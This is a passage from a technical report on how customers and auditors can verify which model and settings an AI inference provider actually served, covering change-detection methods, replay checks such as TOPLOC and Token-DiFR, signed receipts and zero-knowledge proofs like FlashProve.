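Their own method costs $0.14 a year. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them over a batch of requests and compares the averages between two batches. The score is the average size of the difference:

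S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(t) − a₂(t)|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and a₁(t) and a₂(t) are the average log-probabilities of token t in the two batches. If two tokens averaged −0.5 and −1.2 in one batch and −0.7 and −0.9 in the next, the differences are 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.25. The tester then compares S with scores from random splits, as in model equality testing, to see whether chance could explain a score that large.

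Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small models with public weights, each in 58 altered versions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. The smallest change that log-probability tracking reliably detected was one step of fine-tuning, a small update to the weights from one training example. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights less.

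### Detecting a change from single tokens

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding differences decide between them, so repeated requests return both tokens. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token nearly every time.

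To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples five of them 50 times each for a baseline, and three times each at every later check. The distance for each prompt is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share.

For example, suppose the baseline for one prompt is half "A" and half "B". If the next three answers are A, A and B, the share of A has risen from 1/2 to 2/3 and the distance is 1/6. If all three are A, the distance is 1/2. An unchanged model would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. It has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on five such prompts in the same check.

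In laboratory tests, the single-token method detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A version of model equality testing would cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, the single-token method still had an AUC of 0.87.

### What monitoring has found

The log-probability study followed 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Fireworks had the highest rate, 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. One of the other three affected xAI's closed model Grok 4.

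These are probably large changes, because Chauvin and colleagues tried to avoid false alarms by counting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A shift of 1.0 in a log-probability means that the token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The method detects a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but an endpoint that changed by that little might not be among the 37.

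The single-token study checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The match is good evidence that the method works on a live service. The redirect also shows that requests for a model name with a version number can go to another model.

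Neither method is much use on the most expensive closed models. The single-token study covered only cheap endpoints, and its method failed on two with hidden reasoning because the tester couldn't see the first token. The same problem would arise with Claude Fable 5.2, because customers can't turn off its hidden reasoning. The other method needs log-probabilities, which Anthropic didn't return when Cai and colleagues checked in 2025.

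Both methods are also designed for changes that affect every request. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a daily check of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of including an affected one. At 16%, two or three of the 15 would have been affected, probably too few to move the average past the threshold.

### What a detected change leaves open

An alarm shows that the endpoint's output has shifted, but the cause could be new weights, lower precision, an edited system prompt, different chips or a bug. It doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. One of the 37 changes, at a host called Chutes, was probably trivial. The decoded tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer.

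Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A customer who gets no explanation can run a benchmark to see whether quality has fallen, though noise in the results may hide a small drop. An auditor who can re-run requests on a trusted copy of the model has a better chance of catching a bug.

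A provider that tried to evade this kind of monitoring might succeed, but Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught evading it would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

### Are models secretly made worse?

Users often complain that a provider has quietly made a model worse, usually to save money. Published investigations suggest that the model often did get worse, but usually not because the provider was trying to save money.

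After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Complaints about Claude Code the following spring again had real causes, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

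Two of those changes were deliberate, and both traded some quality for speed or brevity. Anthropic explained the change in effort in a message inside the product, but most users kept the new default. None of the three changes affected the API, so a monitor there would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent and found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A growing share of sessions used compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary, and performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Users' set-ups had also become more complex, which may explain some of the decline.

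The hidden limit on Fable 5 comes closest to the complaint, because Anthropic deliberately weakened answers without telling the users who received them. But Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, and it said the limit was meant to avoid speeding up rival AI developers who break its terms.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The best outside evidence is that Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate for all the endpoints they tracked, they would have expected about six. This is evidence against frequent large changes to those models on the API in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT or Codex. It also doesn't test the popular suspicion that models get worse at busy times. Each score compared one 24-hour period with the next, so a slump at the same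 hour every day would have appeared in both and cancelled out.

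## Re-running a sample of the computation

A customer watching an endpoint from outside may notice that its answers have changed, but can't tell whether any one answer came from the right computation. Someone with a copy of the model can check by running it over the same text and comparing the results. Generating the answer again and looking for identical text usually fails, because the text can differ even when both runs are done correctly.

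### Why checking costs less than generating

A model generates one token at a time, so a 500-token answer requires about 500 passes through the whole model, and the chip fetches the weights from memory on each pass. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) explains that fetching the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

A verifier already has the finished text, so it can run the model on every position in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues say this often gives three to five times the throughput of generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained with computing power from contributors who don't have to be trusted, puts the speed-up at up to 100 times.

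Checking a random sample of answers takes less computing than checking all of them. If checking an answer takes a quarter of the computing needed to generate it, checking 1% of answers adds 0.25% to the total. In INTELLECT-2, contributors were rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work. They didn't know which answers the verifier would check, so they had a reason to produce every answer properly.

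If a share p of answers is wrong and the verifier checks k at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong answer is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the provider's total traffic doesn't appear in this formula, so a verifier needs no bigger sample for a large provider than for a small one. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, a random sample of 373 would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one. But including one helps only if the verifier can recognise a single wrong answer, and some of the methods below have to pool many answers first.

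### What the verifier needs

The verifier needs the model's weights and the full text as tokens, including the system prompt and any hidden reasoning. Some methods also need the sampling settings and the random seed.

Customers can get all of this for many models with public weights. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with special access can do the check.

Public weights aren't always enough to re-run a computation if the provider uses a quantized version, because people can quantize the same model in slightly different ways. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None included enough information for someone else to re-create its file exactly from the original weights. In a closer study of four repositories, they re-created seven of eight files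 after supplying two details missing from the published descriptions. A verifier is therefore safer getting the quantized file itself than making one from a label such as "4-bit".

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the model's internal values

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Storing them all would take too much space. For 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each, the activations from the last layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would fill 6.7 terabytes.

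TOPLOC stores only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. The provider encodes each set in 258 bytes as a polynomial, an equation for a curve that passes through every stored point.

For example, with two values instead of 128, suppose the largest activations are 5, at position 3 in the list, and 13, at position 7. The line y = 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the provider needs to send only 2 and −1. The verifier runs the model, finds the largest values at positions 3 and 7, and puts those positions into the equation to recover the provider's 5 and 13. If the verifier's largest values were at other positions, the equation would return meaningless numbers.

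The verifier then compares the two sets of values. Computers store a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For the 16-bit format that Ong and colleagues mainly used, TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also rejects the answer if the mantissas are too far apart.

The number of differing exponents clearly separated honest runs from changed ones:

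| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, with different chips or software | At most 28 |
| The right model, with a changed system prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The changed prompts included an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement and a short one to praise tacos. TOPLOC also detected a provider using 16-bit numbers when the verifier expected 32-bit ones. It made no errors in these tests, though Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same results.

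Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits to be hard to detect too. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds fails to detect quantization. However, a classifier they trained on TOPLOC fingerprints detected 4-bit quantization from a few tokens, so the fingerprints do contain the necessary information.

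A matching fingerprint shows that the activations correspond to the text, but not that the model wrote the text, because a model produces activations for any text it reads. A provider that got the text elsewhere would still have to run the right model over it to produce a valid fingerprint, which would reduce its savings.

### Token-DiFR: checking each choice of token

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, checks whether the model would have chosen the tokens in the answer. The provider doesn't have to compute a fingerprint, but the verifier must know the random seed and how the provider's software uses it.

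The method relies on how most serving software chooses tokens at random. The model gives every possible next token a score. For each token, the software multiplies a random number by the temperature and adds the result to the score, then picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so anyone who has the seed can regenerate them.

The check works as follows:

1. The provider generates an answer using an agreed seed.
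2. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the answer, which gives the scores for every position.
3. The verifier generates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the scores, and finds the token with the highest total at each position. This is the verifier's preferred token.
4. The verifier subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for the preferred token. If they are the same token, the gap is zero.
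5. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and flags the provider if the average is above a threshold set from honest runs.

The gap at each position is:

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T × g[t*])

Here t̂ is the verifier's preferred token and t* is the provider's. ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number added to it, and T is the temperature.

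Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model is choosing between three words:

| Word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4.00 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| stream | 3.50 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| lake | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The verifier's preferred word is "stream". If the provider returned "river", the gap would be 0.05, which could come from rounding. If it returned "lake", the gap would be 3.75, which is far too large to come from rounding.

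The verifier reads the provider's actual text at every step, so an early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. If the provider's model generated "New York City" where the verifier's copy gave "Queens" a higher probability, the copy would still continue from "New York City".

### How well Token-DiFR works

When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens usually match the re-run. Honest runs with vLLM matched on 97% to 100% of tokens across three models. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits lowered the match rate to 92% or 93%. For Llama 3.1 8B, an honest run would have about three mismatches in 300 tokens, and a 4-bit run about 24.

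Another project found a similar rate for honest runs. *SpecPilot* (2026), which uses AI to develop faster serving software, replays text to check that the new software hasn't introduced bugs. When it replayed the output of ordinary software, 0.72% of tokens differed, and almost all of those were near-ties.

A match on one token is weak evidence for the provider's claim. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because a model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token. The verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens.

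Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the probability that a batch of tokens from a misconfigured provider scores worse than a batch from an honest one. They detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

| What was wrong | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
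|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The cache in the third row holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, which providers sometimes compress to save memory.

AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag many honest providers. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the result for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell from 0.9993 to 0.9768. It reached 1.0000 at 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few answers.

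Token-DiFR worked least well when the provider and verifier used different hardware. Normal variation in honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips was large enough to hide the small temperature change and a simulated bug that made the software choose randomly between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. When the verifier matched the provider's chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both. On mixed hardware, giving more weight to rare large gaps also revealed the bug, with an AUC of 1.0 at 10,000 tokens.

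Different software can change the results more than different chips do. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the genuine Qwen weights in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average gap was 0.06, slightly larger than the 0.05 for the 4-bit version. (These averages leave out tokens that the verifier's settings would never have allowed.) The researchers excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main set of honest results for this model, and say that users have to decide which differences to accept. The reported accuracy for this model therefore depends partly on a judgement about which runs count as honest.

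With the smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect 8-bit quantization, which the rank-based test of endpoints often missed. Replaying with the seed is more sensitive because it rules out nearly every answer except the one the model should have given, including plausible answers that a test of the text alone has to accept.

The experiments don't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check it, but the provider would have to record how it chose each token.

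### Activation-DiFR: a result from two tokens

When the provider and verifier choose the same token, Token-DiFR learns nothing about how close their calculations were. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares activations instead. The provider multiplies the activations at a token by a matrix of random numbers, which compresses thousands of values to as few as two. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the results:

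d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

P is the shared matrix, a is the provider's list of activations and â is the verifier's. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so lists that are far apart are likely to stay far apart after compression.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed about 16 tokens to detect the 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. When the provider used A100 chips and the verifier used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

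Activation-DiFR doesn't need the seed, but like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it with Token-DiFR where confidence matters most.

### A check of five Llama hosts

At temperature zero there are no random choices, so Token-DiFR works without a seed, and customers can already use it on models with public weights. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used it to test five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens, and compared the average gaps with the gaps from their own copies of the model run at several precisions.

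Groq's score was close to that of the full 16-bit model it advertised, and Silicon Flow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that any of the five served a worse model than it advertised.

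A check at temperature zero detects honest mistakes well, but it is weak evidence about a provider that treats such requests differently from others. Checking ordinary traffic requires providers to accept a seed with each request and use a known sampling procedure. vLLM already supports both. If a provider won't do this, the verifier can use the average log-probability of the provider's tokens instead, but needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect problems such as quantization.

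### Making inference exactly repeatable

If honest runs always gave identical results, the verifier could just check whether two results were equal. One way to make results identical is to use batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, and batch-invariant ones, such as Thinking Machines Lab's, give the same results however busy the server is.

Early versions of batch-invariant kernels were slow. LMSYS measured slowdowns of 24% to 55% with its own, depending on the set-up, and recommended them mainly for debugging. The slowdown seems to be shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on its model, describes using such kernels throughout the system with minimal overhead overall and negligible overhead when generating text. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, replays the tokens in fixed-size passes before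 releasing them, and goes back to correct any that differ.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can vary when the software splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses stored results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, each in two set-ups. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups gave identical results in every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four showed differences in every kind of test, and neither vLLM set-up matched once in 90 comparisons that varied how the software split the prompt.

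Vosti, the researchers' own system, comes with a computer-checked proof that such choices don't affect the result. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode, but was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. Qin and colleagues point out that a repeatable system can still produce the same wrong result every time.

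Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that providers don't need special kernels. Ordinary vLLM and Hugging Face software gave bit-for-bit identical results in repeated runs as long as the conditions stayed the same. The provider would have to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in their quantized form
- how it divided the model between chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
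- the number of requests in the batch at each step

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the last is usually one extra number per step, so keeping the record adds almost no overhead for the provider. The exceptions were some kernels for quantized models that add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes with them. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the models affected.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced about 71 million intermediate values without error. It failed on some very short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software used a kernel that the program didn't cover. The program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most of the leading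 models are of this type.

Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a large model would take about three server processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating the chips. Checking that many would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreported 0.1% of its computation. The estimate is rough, but the cost would be small for a regulator or a large customer.

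Exact replay is the strictest of these checks because a single changed bit counts as a failure, but it also depends most on the provider's records. For now, it is probably most useful to an auditor working with one cooperative provider, while Token-DiFR better suits a customer comparing several hosts of a public model.

### What a replay shows about the token count

An auditor who has the full list of tokens can count them, but confirming that the model generated them is harder. Activation fingerprints alone aren't enough, because they would also match reasoning that someone added afterwards.

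Token-DiFR gives better evidence, because the seed leaves few tokens the model could have chosen at each step. Filler from another source should produce many large gaps. The method should also help when the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. If a model generated "Dam" and "ascus" but the provider reported "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", the replay would show a mismatch at the first token. The statistical audit by Artola Velasco and colleagues needs many replies, because it can compare the reported count only with an estimated average. These advantages are inferred from how Token-DiFR works. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on wrong settings and bugs, not on inflated bills.

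A replay can also expose a hidden instruction that makes the model reason longer, if the auditor knows which prompt the provider was supposed to use. These checks don't help if the provider bills from a different record than the one it gives the auditor, so the auditor also has to compare its count with the customer's usage report.

### What the provider has to reveal

An outside auditor can re-run a closed model only if the provider shares the model's weights or gives the auditor controlled access to them. The auditor also sees customers' prompts and the reasoning that providers hide from customers. Exact replay reveals the provider's chips, software and custom kernels as well.

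In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but their content never did. An auditor could therefore re-run one customer's request without reading the others, though in some systems it would also need to know their lengths.

A provider that won't share any of this can still run the checks on its own traffic. This would help it find bugs like the ones that affected Claude in 2025, but customers would have to take its word for the results.

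Some proposals try to keep the data confidential during an outside check. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that decrypts a request inside an isolated part of a processor, re-runs it there, and then erases the secrets. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to audit a small share of requests without access to the model's internals. The paper reports that this can detect model substitution, quantization and overbilling while reducing throughput by less than 1%.

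## Asking for a cryptographic proof

An auditor needs a copy of the model to re-run an answer, and the provider of a closed model has good reasons not to share one. A customer can instead ask the provider to send evidence with each answer. A signature takes the least computation, and it records what the provider claimed. A zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation, but a false claim can't pass verification unless the cryptography or the software fails.

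### Signed receipts

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to add digital signatures to existing AI services without changing how their requests and answers work. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *AEX* calls the signed statement an attestation, but the method doesn't need special hardware.

A signed exchange has four steps:

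1. The customer adds a field to the request asking for a signature, usually with a nonce, a random number that the customer uses only once.
2. The provider's software puts the request and the answer into a standard format, so that spacing and the order of fields don't matter, and computes a hash of each.
3. The provider signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to the answer.
4. The customer computes the same hashes from its own copies and checks the signature.

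If someone changed the request or the answer on the way, the hashes won't match. The nonce helps the customer notice an old signature attached to a new request. If the customer marks the signature as required, a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

Some gateways legitimately add fields to a request, such as a tracking number. The customer can therefore choose whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the hash also records which of those fields were absent, so nobody can add one unnoticed.

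Many services stream an answer in pieces, and a signature on each piece wouldn't show that a piece was missing. AEX links the pieces in a chain that starts from the request. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about 1071 and 462 in two pieces, "The answer" and "is 21". With H as the hash function, the chain is:

chain₀ = H(r, e)

chain₁ = H(chain₀, H(1, "The answer"))

chain₂ = H(chain₁, H(2, "is 21"))

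Here r is the hash of the customer's request, and e is the hash of the request after any rewriting that the customer has agreed to trust. If there was no rewriting, e equals r. The provider signs chain₂ and sends the signature with the last piece.

Dropping, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. Attaching the same two pieces to a different question also changes it, because the chain would start from a different chain₀. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so a customer whose connection breaks can still verify the part that arrived.

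Companies between the customer and the provider can add signed receipts for changes they make. If one of them filters or repackages a streamed answer, AEX no longer allows signatures on parts of the stream. The customer then gets a record that links the complete answer the provider sent to the complete answer the customer received.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that the provider made a statement, but the statement may be false. If a provider signed a usage report with 348 output tokens, it couldn't later say that it had reported 300, but the model could still have generated only 300. Guan says that AEX doesn't show which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

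Signatures would be more useful against resellers. Guan cites the audit by Zhang and colleagues as a reason for developing AEX. If the original developer signed its answers, a reseller that substituted another model couldn't produce the developer's signature. The customer would have to check that the key belonged to the developer, because a reseller can sign answers with its own key.

A signed usage report would also help in a billing dispute, since a customer's own log is only one side's account. But the developer has to agree to sign it, and Guan has so far tested AEX only on a local prototype with a simulated gateway, proxy and provider.

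### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The secret data here are the model's weights and, in some systems, its hidden prompts and reasoning. Most systems follow four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, usually once for each version of a model.
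2. The provider answers a request.
3. The provider produces a proof that the committed weights lead from the request to the answer.
4. The customer, or anyone else with the fingerprint, the request, the answer and the proof, runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof.

In the third step, the provider's software writes the model's calculation as a very long list of equations. The customer doesn't have to check them one by one because of a property of polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 5x + 6. Two different polynomials with no power of x higher than d are equal at no more than d values of x.

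Suppose a provider claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) equals x² + 6x + 6. The correct expansion is x² + 5x + 6, which matches the provider's answer only at x = 0. A verifier who tries one value of x chosen at random from a huge range will almost certainly find the error. Proof systems encode the long list of equations as polynomials and test them at random points in much the same way. FlashProve-Next, Song's system, draws the points from a set of about 2¹⁹² numbers.

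The provider could cheat if it knew the points in advance. The software therefore calculates them from a hash of everything the provider has committed to, so changing a claim changes the points. To keep the weights secret, the provider mixes random numbers into the values it reveals.

### What proofs cost

Proofs used to be far too slow for large models. According to Song, a 2024 system called ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a calculation by a version of GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards. The same year, zkLLM proved a calculation by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) on an A100 chip.

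Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic developed it with researchers from MIT and the Swiss university EPFL. FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that doesn't require the provider and verifier to exchange messages.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Maverick had been the subject of just one proof before then, which needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds for the same number.

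*Sable* (2026) describes another recent system and compares the three by proving time per parameter and token. These are the approximate times for 1,000 tokens that follow from the published figures:

| System | Date | Model | Proving time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 390 seconds |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 9 seconds |
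| *Sable* | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 15 to 24 seconds |

Part of the improvement comes from better chips, and the systems don't all prove the same thing. Maverick also uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. FlashProve's result is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts would probably take more computation per token, because the model relates each token to more preceding tokens.

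FlashProve's proofs still take about 71 to 93 times as much chip time as processing the same text in a single pass, which is how an auditor re-runs an answer.

Proving every answer would therefore be very expensive, but a provider could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to the cost of processing the text. Sampling would deter cheating only if the provider had to finalize its record of each answer before learning which ones it had to prove.

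Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. That is manageable for a single disputed answer, but a customer who checked 1,000 answers one after another would download 19 gigabytes and wait almost five hours.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois, whose group works on such proofs. It describes real-time proofs for the most capable models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For short texts, FlashProve already proves tokens faster than people read them, so the bigger problem is how many chips a provider would need to prove tokens for all its customers.

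### Proving a copy of the model

Most of these systems prove a calculation that differs slightly from the one the provider runs for customers. Production systems use floating-point numbers, which computers round after almost every step. Proof systems work with integers, and reproducing this rounding in a proof takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually convert the model to integers and prove what that version computes. FlashProve, for example, proved a calculation that used an integer version of Maverick's 4-bit weights.

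A valid proof shows that the integer copy would give this answer. The production model usually chooses the same tokens, but the choices may differ when two tokens are nearly tied. Song cites a 2026 system by Lim and Yong in which the integer copy and a 32-bit version of the model, each picking its most probable token, matched only about 85% of the time.

When the two disagree, an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. A customer might take the missing proof as a sign of cheating. A missing proof can also leak information, because the disagreement depends on values inside the model that the provider wants to hide. Song calculates that even if only one answer in a million lacked a proof, someone who sent about a million requests could learn something about those values.

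The provider could avoid any mismatch by serving the integer copy to customers, but it would then have to give up the software it normally uses to run the model quickly. *Sable* specifies every rounding step exactly, which removes any doubt about the right result. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge yet, so it suits models with public weights better than closed ones.

### FlashProve-Next: proving what the service ran

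Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026 as a proposal for proving the production calculation itself. Despite the name, it doesn't come from the team behind FlashProve.

A FlashProve-Next proof is meant to show four things:

- The provider has a record of a calculation that matches the configuration it committed to, including the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens.
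- In that record, the model produced this visible answer to this request, with all hidden prompts and hidden reasoning included.
- The share of the calculation that falls outside the allowance for rounding is below a public limit.
- The share of generated tokens that break the rule for choosing tokens is below another public limit.

The proof doesn't show which chip did the work or when. Song argues that this gap doesn't help a dishonest provider, because producing a valid record afterwards would take at least as much work as running the model honestly.

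The provider runs its model with its normal software and records intermediate values. The proving software then picks parts of the calculation at random. For each part, it recomputes the result from the inputs the production system actually used and allows only as much error as rounding could cause. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, small errors don't build up as they do between a model and its integer copy.

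The allowance depends on how the provider's chips and software round numbers. With the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, Song found errors up to 31 times larger than the allowance on one small model, so an honest provider using those settings would have failed the check. More precise settings reduced the model's speed by 1.2% to 2.7%. In later tests on five models, the method made no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks.

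### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

The configuration that the provider commits to includes hidden prompts and the instructions that set the reasoning effort. If the provider secretly changed either one for some customers, the configuration it used for them would no longer match its commitment. The customer would know that the model had processed the committed prompt, but not what the prompt contained.

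The random checks also cover hidden reasoning. The system numbers every generated token in order, whether it belongs to the reasoning, a tool call or the visible answer, and can select any of them for checking. The usage report is part of the public statement, so the proof connects the reported number of reasoning tokens to the recorded calculation, which CoIn and PALACE do not do.

The proof doesn't cover everything customers receive. A summary of the reasoning comes from a different model, so it would need its own commitment and proof. The first version also excludes log-probabilities and customer-chosen sampling settings. If the model reasons less than usual under the committed prompt, the proof will still be valid.

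### How many random checks are enough

The system separately checks input processing, output generation, and the choice of each token. If it combined the first two checks, a long prompt could take up most of the checking. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generation would account for only about 5% of the computation.

The formula is the same as for re-running a random sample of answers. If at least a share σ of one of these groups is wrong, the chance that k checks all miss it is at most (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, σ is 0.5 and k is 105, so the chance is at most one in 2¹⁰⁵. Song chose such a small probability because a dishonest provider could make many attempts. If the provider made 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, the chance that even one would succeed is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. With 105 checks in each of the three groups, each answer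 requires 315 checks.

In a version that requires less computation, the customer or an auditor supplies a random number after the provider has fixed its record. This limits the provider's repeated attempts, so the system needs only 153 checks to keep the chance of a false proof below about one in a million.

With the default settings, a provider could deviate in just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. The same limit applies to the generated tokens, including the hidden ones. A stricter limit requires more checks and makes the proof more expensive:

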